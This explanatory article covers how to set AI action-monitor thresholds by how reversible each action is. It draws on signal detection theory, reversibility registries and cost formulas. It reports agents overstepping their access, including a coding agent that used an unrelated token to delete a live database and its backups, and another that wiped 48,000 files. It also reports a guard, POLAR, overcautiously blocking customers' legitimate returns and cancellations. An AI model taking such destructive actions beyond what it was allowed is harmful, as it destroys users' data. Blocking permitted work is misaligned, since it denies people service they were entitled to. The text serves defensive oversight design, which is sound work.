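# Setting AI monitor thresholds by how reversible the screened action is

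## What an AI monitor decides and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on computer systems by running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling other companies' services. An AI monitor is a model that reviews each action the agent proposes before the action runs, and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Monitors sometimes stop work that users wanted and sometimes let through actions that do damage. How often each error happens depends partly on how good the monitor is and partly on how strict its operator has made it. The operator can make it stricter for some kinds of action than for others.

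Suppose a small company asks an agent to tidy up its customer records. The agent proposes to edit a configuration file, email everyone on the customer list, and delete a database that looks like an unused copy, and the monitor gives each action a 5% probability of harm. One in twenty edits with that score has to be reverted, which takes a minute if the company keeps old versions of its files. Nobody can unsend a wrong email, but it usually leads to just an apology and some embarrassment. One in twenty deletions with that score destroys live records, possibly permanently.

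A monitor that stopped everything at 5% or above would hold up nineteen good edits to save a minute's work. If it instead let everything under 50% run, about one in twenty such deletions would lose a database. All three actions are equally likely to be mistakes, but the harm from a mistake varies so much that any single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, went down for more than 30 hours after a coding agent on a routine task erased its database, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The hosting company, Railway, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026). A customer who deleted a storage volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent the same deletion through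 the programming interface, where it ran at once and could not be undone by the customer. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the interface. So the name of a command is a poor guide to its reversibility, meaning how fully and reliably someone can undo its effects and how much time, work or money that takes. The actions in an action class, the group that shares one threshold, must be alike in reversibility and in how much harm they do if nobody undoes them.

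### From proposed action to decision

The monitor sits between the agent's proposed action and the system that would carry it out. Monitors differ in what they read. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a fairly typical design, in which the monitor receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete details of the proposed action, a description of the tool and notes on the tool's effects, but not the agent's reasoning. The original request is important because a command to delete a database looks much the same whether or not anyone asked for it.

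The monitor uses this material to produce a score, such as a number from 0 to 100 or a probability. The operator compares the score with a cutoff. If the score is an estimated probability of harm, the cutoff is called the block threshold, and the monitor blocks any action that scores at or above it. A lower block threshold is stricter. Some monitors, like the guard just described, return only the word "allow" or "block", so the operator has no threshold to adjust. The model still switches from "allow" to "block" at some level of apparent risk, but nobody has set that level deliberately.

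Some actions can be decided before they reach the monitor. *HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a trigger in front of the monitor that lets some actions through, blocks others and sends the rest to the monitor. A feedback stage then turns the monitor's assessment into guidance so that the agent can continue the task safely. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* instead ends the whole run when it blocks. It also treats its own crashes and timeouts as blocks, so a few of its false blocks may be unrelated to any score. Error counts should cover the whole chain, including actions that the trigger let through uninspected.

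A monitor that can ask a person needs a rule for when to ask. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, train a monitor that assigns probabilities to execute, ask and refuse. If refuse is at least as probable as each of the others, the monitor refuses, and no setting overrides that. Otherwise it calculates execute's share of the combined probability of execute and ask, and compares that share with a threshold. For example, if the monitor assigns 60% to execute, 30% to ask and 10% to refuse, execute's share is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 67%. That is enough for the action to run with a threshold of 50%, but with a threshold of 90% the monitor asks.

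That threshold works the opposite way from a block threshold, since it sets how strongly the monitor must favour running the action, and raising it makes the monitor stricter. Turned round, the share on "ask" is 33%, and the monitor asks if the cutoff is 10% but not if it is 50%. (This share is a measure of how much the action calls for a question, which is not quite the same thing as a probability of harm.)

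Chen and colleagues object to safeguards that work by category. In their example, a write to a scratch file and a command that wipes users' home directories can both be labeled "unsafe". This is a good objection to rules that block a whole category regardless of circumstances, but a weaker one to setting a threshold for each action class, because the score still depends on the individual action and its context. The class only determines how high the score can go before the monitor steps in.

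### The four outcomes

An action is either harmless and wanted, or it is harmful or unauthorized. The monitor either lets it run or stops it. Asking a person counts as a stop, since the action doesn't run until someone answers.

| | The monitor lets it run | The monitor stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and wanted | Correct allow | False block |
| Harmful or unauthorized | False allow | Correct block |

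Two rates describe the whole table. The catch rate, H, is the share of harmful actions the monitor stops, and the false-block rate, F, is the share of harmless actions it stops. The other two rates follow by subtraction. For example, a monitor with a catch rate of 80% lets 20% of harmful actions run. Machine-learning papers call the catch rate recall, and doctors call it sensitivity, though psychologists use that word for something else.

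A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a monitor tends to make. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with language models deciding whether a request called for the use of a tool, which is a different job from monitoring but has the same four outcomes. Two of the models had almost identical balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it on most requests, including many where it should not have. A monitor that behaved like the first model would let a great deal of harm through, and one that behaved like the second would raise so many false alarms that it would be exhausting to work with.

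### Two distributions and a cut

Signal detection theory separates how good a detector is from how strict it is. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as when a listener has to report whether a faint tone has sounded. An influential book by David Green and John Swets (1966) set out the theory and its uses in psychology. The theory applies to any task of telling two kinds of thing apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its applications.

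When a monitor's scores are plotted for a large set of actions already known to be harmless or harmful, the harmless actions form a hump towards the low end and the harmful ones form a hump further up. The humps overlap because some harmless actions look alarming, such as deleting a test database at the user's request, and some harmful ones look routine, such as an ordinary email that goes to the wrong list. The threshold is a vertical line on this plot, and the monitor stops every action to the right of it. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that fall to the right of the line, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that do.

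Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example that applies directly to AI monitors. Harmless scores average 0 and harmful scores average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives a catch rate of 93.3% and a false-block rate of 30.9%, as shown in the first row below. The other rows raise the threshold and keep the same two distributions.

| Position of the cut | Catch rate (H) | False-block rate (F) | d′ | c |
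|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.0 | +1.0 |

Each step down the table reduces false blocks but increases false allows. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-block rate for every possible threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked harmful action scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. This area is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation, and about 0.92 for the monitor in the table.

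The last two columns come from these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two humps in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut relative to their midpoint. In the first row, z(0.933) is 1.5 and z(0.309) is −0.5, so d′ is 2.0 and c is −0.5. Moving the cut changes c but not d′.

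Only a change in the humps can improve both error rates. If a better monitor moved their centres three standard deviations apart, a threshold of 1.5 would catch 93.3% of harmful actions and block 6.7% of harmless ones. This matches the first row's catch rate with about a fifth of its false blocks. A stronger model might achieve this, or better information might, such as a record of which databases are live.

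The sign of c is easy to misread because its meaning depends on what "yes" stands for. When "yes" means "block", a monitor with a positive c needs a lot of evidence before it blocks. Psychologists call such a criterion conservative, but it makes the monitor lenient. Dong and colleagues use "yes" to mean "act", so a positive c in their results describes a model that is reluctant to act, which most people would call cautious.

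Measuring d′ and c separately matters because problems with them need different fixes. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their criterion changes, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. Similarly, if a monitor misses too much because its c is high, and its d′ is respectable, the operator can lower the block threshold right away, but if its d′ is low, a lower threshold will mostly produce more false blocks.

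The formulas for d′ and c assume that both humps are normal curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three language models answering factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. Monitoring actions is a different task, but there is no strong reason to expect equal widths there either. When the widths differ, d′ varies with the cut even though the monitor stays the same. One pair of error rates is not enough to detect this problem. If the monitor gives graded scores, the operator can avoid it by trying many cuts and comparing whole ROC curves.

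If a monitor catches ten out of ten harmful actions in a small test, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and to the number of false blocks, and 1 to the total number of harmful actions and of harmless actions. H then becomes 10.5 / 11, or about 95%.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

H and F describe the monitor's behaviour on harmful and harmless actions separately. A user whose action is blocked wants to know how likely the block is to be right, which also depends on the base rate, the share of screened actions that are harmful.

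Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-block rate of 1%. It correctly blocks 8 actions. It also blocks 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. Of some 108 blocks, 8 are right, or about 7%. In general, with b for the base rate:

share of blocks that are right = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

When the condition being tested for is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test has an error rate of only 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

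Catching more harmful actions barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. If the monitor above caught all 10 harmful actions, that share would rise from 7% to 9%. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 44%. Axelsson found the same pattern in software that watches computer logs for intruders. He imagined a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At that false-alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce the share of genuine alarms only to 58%.

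By comparison, 99.98% of the monitor's allows are right, since only 2 of the about 9,892 actions it lets run are harmful. But that figure offers almost no reassurance, because 99.9% of the actions would have been harmless with no monitor at all. Plain accuracy is an even worse measure, because a monitor that never blocked anything would score 99.9%, while this one, which catches eight in ten harmful actions, scores 99.0%.

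Because harmful actions are so rare, this monitor can catch most of them only by also blocking actions that are probably harmless. Under the equal-width normal model, a catch rate of 80% and a false-block rate of 1% correspond to a d′ of about 3.2. A score right at the block threshold is then about 10.5 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. There are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so an action with that score has odds of harm of 10.5 to 999, or a probability of about 1%. The monitor therefore blocks any action with at least about a 1% probability of harm. If it blocked only actions with at least a 50% probability of harm, it would make less than one false block in the 10,000 actions, but its catch rate would fall to about 28%, and about seven of the ten harmful actions would run.

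That trade-off might be a good one for file edits, but it would be terrible for deletions. Deletions are also rarer, so a strict threshold for them would cause fewer interruptions. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 actions are harmless edits and 20 are harmless deletions. A threshold strict enough to stop 31% of harmless actions, as in the first row of the earlier table, would interrupt nearly 2,800 edits, which nobody would tolerate. If it applied only to deletions, it would interrupt about six.

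## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An operator who wants a stricter threshold for deletions first needs to sort actions by what it would take to recover from them, because some deletions are easy to undo and some other actions destroy data. Someone can restore a deleted file in a minute if its folder has a full version history, but saving a new file over the only copy of an old one can destroy a month's work.

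### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, R0 to R4. The examples below come from their registry, a catalogue of 536 tools that agents can call. (Git is the system most programmers use to keep a history of their files.)

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Read rows from a database | Act freely |
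| R1, restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Commit changes in Git | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Close a browser tab | Ask each time |
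| R4, irreversible | No step can recall the effect or make up for it | Change rows in a database | Never act alone |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords, the availability of a service and anything physical.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action ran. The actor must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose an agent edits the price list on a shop's website. The site keeps old versions and the agent's account can republish them, so the first two conditions hold. But if a customer has already ordered at the wrong price, the third fails, and restoring the old page doesn't change that order.

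A log of every old value meets the first condition, but it doesn't meet the second for someone who lacks permission to write those values back. The same deletion can therefore be R1 for an administrator and R3 for an agent with a restricted account.

When an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. Editing a report may be R1, but a single command that edits the report and emails it to a client is R4, because Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible.

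Of the 536 tools, 333 (62%) are R0, 31 are R1, 18 are R2, 39 are R3 and 115 (21%) are R4. Among the tools that change anything, 57% are irreversible (R4). However, these figures count tools in a catalogue, and an agent may call a harmless tool thousands of times for every call to an irreversible one.

### How far to trust a label

Many tools already come with labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning it deals with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the remaining tools, open-world ones became R4, other destructive ones became R3, and the rest became R1.

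The makers' labels could be compared with the registry for 481 tools, and they gave a different class for 118, about a quarter. The labels were stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. Ten tools were labeled read-only although the registry classes them as irreversible. Both can be right, since a tool can leave the user's data untouched and still disclose it to someone outside. If an operator required approval for every tool classed R2 or higher, using the makers' labels instead of the registry would remove the approval requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41 others.

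The registry is a draft, though, which its makers wrote with help from AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry. He was stricter on 67 tools and more lenient on six. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. His ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools listed in the registry as R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 listed as R1, R2 or R3. He kept just one of the 31 tools listed as restorable in that class.

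The ratings came from one coauthor working largely from AI suggestions, so they are not an independent check and could be wrong where the registry is right. Still, the pattern is unsurprising. Reading is usually easy to tell from publishing, but whether an action in between is restorable depends on who can restore it and who might have seen the result, and a tool's description rarely covers either. R1 labels deserve the most suspicion, because an action wrongly placed there gets too lenient a threshold.

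### Asking a person by class alone

An operator could ask a person about every action in R2 or above, without using the monitor's score. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the effect of such a rule on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in simulated customer-service and office tasks. The benchmark had planted an attack in 949 of the runs and none in the other 1,209. They compared their class-based guard with a cruder rule that asks before any action that writes data.

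They had hoped that the guard would interrupt harmless work less often than the crude rule, but it did not. On the 1,209 harmless runs, the crude rule would have triggered 1,895 prompts and the guard 1,904, about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Nearly every action that wrote anything in these tasks was R2 or above, so the finer classes prevented almost no prompts.

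The guard did better than the crude rule on attacks. The researchers could tie a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. The guard would have asked about that action in all 29, and the crude rule would have in 18. The whole difference came from treating some web requests as possible leaks. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reads, the guard's figure also fell to 18.

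An action's reversibility class is better used to set the monitor's threshold than to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. Issuing a refund that a customer has asked for may be irreversible, and a rule based on class alone would then require confirmation for every such refund. If a monitor gives the refund a 0.1% probability of harm, it can let the refund through even under a block threshold of 1%.

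### Other ways of drawing the lines

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes to work out what an agent should do when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file does. Compensable actions have only an approximate remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions have no affordable remedy at all, and their examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data with no backup. ("Idempotent" is an unfortunate name for the first class. Programmers use it for any action that has the same result whether it runs once or twice, and deleting a file fits that definition perfectly well.)

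By these definitions, once a compensable action has gone wrong, remedying it involves some loss, which better planning by the agent cannot avoid. If the action was irreversible, no remedy exists. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the only way to reduce such losses is to change the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding an undo function or leaving the irreversible step until last. A monitor's last chance to prevent the loss entirely is therefore just before the action runs.

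The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a nonprofit coalition of companies and researchers, also lists sending communications as irreversible. Each classification fits some emails. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't help once a list of salaries has gone to the wrong person. An operator whose agent sends a lot of email would do well to divide it into at least two classes by content and recipient.

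*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler scheme in a research prototype from Microsoft. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is labeled "never", so it runs at once, while uploading a file is labeled "always", so the system asks the user first. The "maybe" label is useful for actions such as clicking a button, which could open a menu or place an order. In those cases, a language model looks at the particular click and decides whether to ask. But the labels only record how sure the developer is that an action is irreversible, so they don't distinguish a booking that the user can cancel for a small fee from one that the user can't cancel at all.

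### A graded score and what it missed

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. A person first writes down, for each tool, how to undo its effects and how confident they are that the method works. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these notes for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and scores each step:

- An exact undo scores the author's confidence in it, such as 0.99.
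- An undo that works only under certain conditions scores the same if they hold, and 0 if they don't.
- A remedy that leaves some loss scores the confidence multiplied by one minus the loss. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, that is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.
- An irreversible step or an effect on the outside world scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step makes the whole score zero. This resembles the rule that the worst effect sets the class. POLAR refuses any action that scores below 0.80, including the third example above. This cutoff depends only on reversibility, not on how likely the action is to be wrong, so it is not a block threshold in the sense used here.

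The score is also coarser than it looks. Among 979 approved plans, it took only four values: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Each value came from one kind of note, so the scores worked much like class labels.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest did worse. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

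In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are often entitled to request. This probably explains the losses there, since blocking these actions because they are hard to undo stops the agent from doing its job.

The search for an undo may have contributed little even to the airline gains. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed so many of the notes that POLAR refused almost every action that changed anything. That version gained 0.087, slightly more than the full version's 0.080. The intervals overlap widely, so the difference means little, but the test provides no evidence that the search added anything to plain refusal. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

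### What a tool's name leaves out

A tool can do very different things depending on its arguments, the details the agent fills in when it calls the tool. A database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call functions that change the data. During Sufi's review, the AI suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page, but it had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

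Whether an action can be undone also depends on the surrounding software. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium (the open-source browser behind Chrome) and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers. A form that saved a local copy after every keystroke recovered everything in all three, so "close tab" could reasonably go in any of several classes depending on the browser and the form.

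An undo that is safe at first may become destructive once other people have added their own work. In another experiment, a simulated colleague changed a file after the agent had edited it. In all eight trials, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the current file with the versions before and after the agent's edit, kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

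After a colleague had committed new work in Git on top of the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, but an operator who ran the command to undo the agent's last action would have undone the colleague's instead.

A reader also can't tell from a tool's name who will see the result. The same command may save a document to a private folder or to one shared with a client. Saving it to the shared folder may disclose confidential information, and restoring a backup can't undo that once the client has read it.

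### When the backups go too

Whether the PocketOS deletion in April 2026 could be undone depended on who could reach the backups. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) summarizes the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. He said the coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live storage volume and its backups. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, added that the token gave access to the whole account and that the deletion had spread to the backups, so they looked unavailable to the customer. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone.

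PocketOS had no recent copy of its data that it could reach and no way to restore one. Railway kept off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-center failure, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

With hindsight, the deletion looks like R3, since an outside company reversed it. But PocketOS could not have counted on that. Another Railway customer lost a volume on April 13, and a Railway employee told them in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

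A later customer accidentally deleted the contents of a database, but not its storage volume, and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called these "two very different scenarios" because the safeguard covered only the deletion of whole volumes. An operator should therefore classify an action by the recovery it can rely on in advance, and not count on a rescue that is at the vendor's discretion.

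Railway's documentation now warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and recommends exporting the data separately. It also notes that restoring a backup removes any newer ones. An agent that hurries to repair its own mistake could therefore make matters worse.

A second case is less certain because it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that a developer had accused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, of deleting 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook links for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the Git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable, and other developers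 criticized the lack of a remote backup. If the account is accurate, the project's version history would have made most edits R1, but the command that destroyed the files could also reach that history.

Backups can also fail. In October 2026, reports spread that an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*), and had to edit the whole season again, which delayed the premiere until 2027. By TV4's account no agent was involved, but an agent with access to the same server and backup would have been taking R3 actions that looked like R1.

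### Saving a copy so that the class changes

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay before volumes are deleted. The deletion command is the same, but using it on an unused volume could now count as R1, as long as someone would notice a mistake within two days. Deleting a live volume still takes a service offline, so it should stay in R3 with other changes to availability, even though the data is safe.

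An operator can often do something similar without the vendor's help, by having the system save a copy just before the action runs. Waghmare and Sufi require the operator to specify what the system will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. They also require the system to confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. If it can't, the action keeps its original class. In their tests, whenever the copy was unavailable, the system treated the edit as R4 and held it back.

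A backup copy changes an action's class only for the effects the copy can undo. Backing up a private file doesn't undo a payment, a change to another file, a new access right or an automatic process that the edit triggers. Waghmare and Sufi also forbid lowering the class of a disclosure for any reason.

Within those limits, the method can work well. Changing rows in a database is normally R4 because the change takes effect at once and leaves nothing to roll back. When the researchers saved the old values first, they could restore them in every trial where nobody else had changed the same row. Where someone had, the reversal detected the change and left the value alone.

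Saving copies barely reduced interruptions in the recorded runs. The agent appended text to files 59 times, and 15 of those cases qualified for a saved copy. Only one of the 15 was in a harmless run, so prompts on harmless runs fell from 1,904 to 1,903. These runs were mostly customer-service tasks, in which agents rarely edit private files. A coding agent edits them constantly and would probably benefit much more, though the study didn't test that.

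### Magnitude and authorization

The operator needs to know how serious the consequences of a wrong action could be, as well as whether it can be undone. Partnership on AI treats these as separate factors and adds a third, the freedom that an agent's design gives it, such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. Permanently deleting an unwanted draft and permanently deleting a customer database are both R4, but only the second can close a business. Taking a hospital's booking system offline for an hour can do serious harm even if the operator can restore every record. R4 is therefore too broad to be a single action class, and each of the five reversibility levels needs to be subdivided by how much harm an action could do.

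Authorization is also separate from reversibility. Whether a customer asked for a refund affects how likely the refund is to be a mistake, so it belongs in the monitor's score, but it doesn't change how hard the refund would be to reverse. POLAR's retail results show what can happen when a system ignores this distinction and refuses legitimate requests because they are hard to undo. The opposite mistake is to assume that an authorized action is safe. Railway's system carried out the PocketOS deletion because the token was valid, but the token's validity had no bearing on whether the data could be recovered.

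### A procedure for assigning classes

1. Start every action in R4. This applies to new tools, and also to familiar tools when the agent calls them with arguments that nobody has considered. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier also puts unrecognized tools in R4, but it is less strict about unfamiliar arguments, since a known tool then keeps the class set for its broadest effect. Starting in R4 will cause some unnecessary interruptions, but fewer than a rule that asks about every R4 action, because a strict threshold still lets through actions with a very low probability of harm.

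2. List everything the action would change with its actual arguments, including any process it would set off and anyone outside who would see the result. The worst effect sets the class.

3. Lower the class only for a narrow, positively described form of the action. "Deletes files in the scratch folder, after checking where any links lead" is a usable description. "Deletes files, and the command doesn't mention production" is not, because it covers everything that the author failed to think of.

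4. Test the recovery before relying on it. Run the action on a disposable copy of the system, let someone else make a change afterwards, and then try to undo the action using only the accounts that would be available in a real incident. Check that the mistake has gone and that the later change has survived. For a deletion, check that the backup survives as well.

5. Let the lower class expire. It should lapse when the undo window closes, when the system can't confirm that a saved copy exists, or when the vendor changes the tool.

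6. Divide each class by magnitude, so that a lost draft and a lost customer database don't share a threshold. The operator can then put a cost on a mistake in each group.

For the small company with the untidy customer records, the configuration edit would probably move down to R1 after one successful test. The email would stay in R4 but in a low-magnitude group, if it contained nothing confidential. The database deletion would stay in R4 with a high magnitude until someone had deleted a copy of the database and successfully restored it.

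## Putting a cost on a wrong allow and a wrong block

Once similar actions share a class, the operator can assign that class an average cost for a false allow (A) and an average cost for a false block (B). Both averages cover only mistakes. The monitor's score already accounts for how likely a particular action is to be a mistake, so an operator who also built that likelihood into A would count it twice.

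### The formula for a false allow

After a harmful action runs, either someone notices and undoes it in time, or the harm stands. Call the chance of undoing it in time s, the cost of undoing it R, and the magnitude of the harm if it stands M. The average cost is then:

A = sR + (1 − s)M

The amounts below are illustrative.

| Action class | M | s | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version-controlled edit | $500 | 0.99 | $10 | about $15 |
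| Shared configuration with a backup | $20,000 | 0.9 | $200 | $2,180 |
| Confidential data sent outside | $50,000 | 0 | – | $50,000 |
| Production data deleted without a backup | $500,000 | 0 | – | $500,000 |

If neither is reversed, a bad configuration change costs 40 times as much as a bad edit. But its A is nearly 150 times as large, because people are less likely to undo it in time. About $2,000 of the $2,180 comes from the one in ten bad configuration changes that nobody reverses.

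R should include whatever is lost before and during the recovery, as well as the minutes someone spends typing the undo command. If a bad configuration takes an online shop down for an hour, R should include the orders lost in that hour. It should also include any later work that the recovery destroys, like the colleague's edits in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

Sometimes a mistake isn't worth undoing. *AquaMend* (2026), which deals with agents such as robots that have acted on a mistaken belief, compares the cost of a rollback with the penalty for leaving the error in place and chooses whichever is lower. By the same reasoning, R should never be higher than M.

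M is the average cost of the wrong actions in the class that nobody undoes, so it should not be set to the worst case or the most common one. A confidential file may go to a supplier who deletes it or to a competitor who uses it, and the $50,000 estimate has to average over both outcomes. The largest costs are also easy to leave out. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), detection, escalation and lost business make up about 63% of the $4.99 million average cost of a breach. An estimate based on fines and legal fees would miss most of that.

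### Estimating the chance of recovery

The value of s depends on whether someone notices the mistake in time and whether the recovery then works. If each happens 95% of the time, s is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

Noticing a mistake can take much longer than operators expect. SecureWorld reports an average of 183 days to identify a data breach and another 64 to contain it. Most agent mistakes should be noticed sooner, because agents, unlike intruders, don't usually try to hide. But if an agent deletes records that a company only opens at tax time, a 48-hour undo window will probably have closed long before anyone looks.

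Recovery also fails more often than the existence of an undo command suggests. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, had a language model repair faults in a test version of a social network. The system's attempts to reverse repairs that went wrong succeeded 55% of the time. The success rate was 90% in a version that first simulated each repair and checked that it was reversible. That version also passed 35% of its actions to a person, presumably including many of the hardest to undo, so the gain may come partly from attempting easier repairs. An operator who assumed an s of 0.9 for the shared configuration when the true figure was 0.55 would calculate A as $2,180 instead of $9,110.

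For payments, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that in 2025 the FBI's recovery team and the banks froze $507 million of $833 million in fraudulent transfers within the United States, or 61%. The FBI's figure for 2023 was 71%. For a $50,000 payment that costs $500 to chase, a fall in s from 0.71 to 0.61 would raise A by a third, from about $14,900 to $19,800. These figures are only a rough guide, since frozen money has not necessarily been returned to its owner, and a supplier who is paid by accident may send the money back.

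The FBI's percentages are shares of money, and the formula works equally well with those. Recovery is often partial. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an agent that destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only some of the data. For a class where partial recovery is common, s can stand for the average share of the loss that recovery saves.

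In the next table, only s changes. The last column assumes the company has added a backup of its production data and restoring it costs $5,000.

| s | Version-controlled edit | Shared configuration | Production data with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $15 | $398 | $9,950 |
| 0.95 | $35 | $1,190 | $29,750 |
| 0.9 | $59 | $2,180 | $54,500 |
| 0.5 | $255 | $10,100 | $252,500 |
| 0 | $500 | $20,000 | $500,000 |

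Each percentage point of s changes A by a hundredth of the gap between M and R, which is about $5 for the edit and $4,950 for the production data. An afternoon is therefore far better spent testing the production backup than refining the estimate of R.

The insurer Allianz's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) estimates that good detection and response could cut the cost of a claim a thousandfold. That may be true of individual claims. A would fall that far on average only if recovery failed at most once in a thousand times, and few operators could show that theirs is that reliable.

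### Rare, very large losses

Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong deletions cost $5,000 and the other costs $5 million. The average is $54,950, and the $5 million deletion accounts for 91% of it. An operator with records of 50 wrong deletions has about a 60% chance of having no $5 million deletion among them, and would then estimate the average at $5,000.

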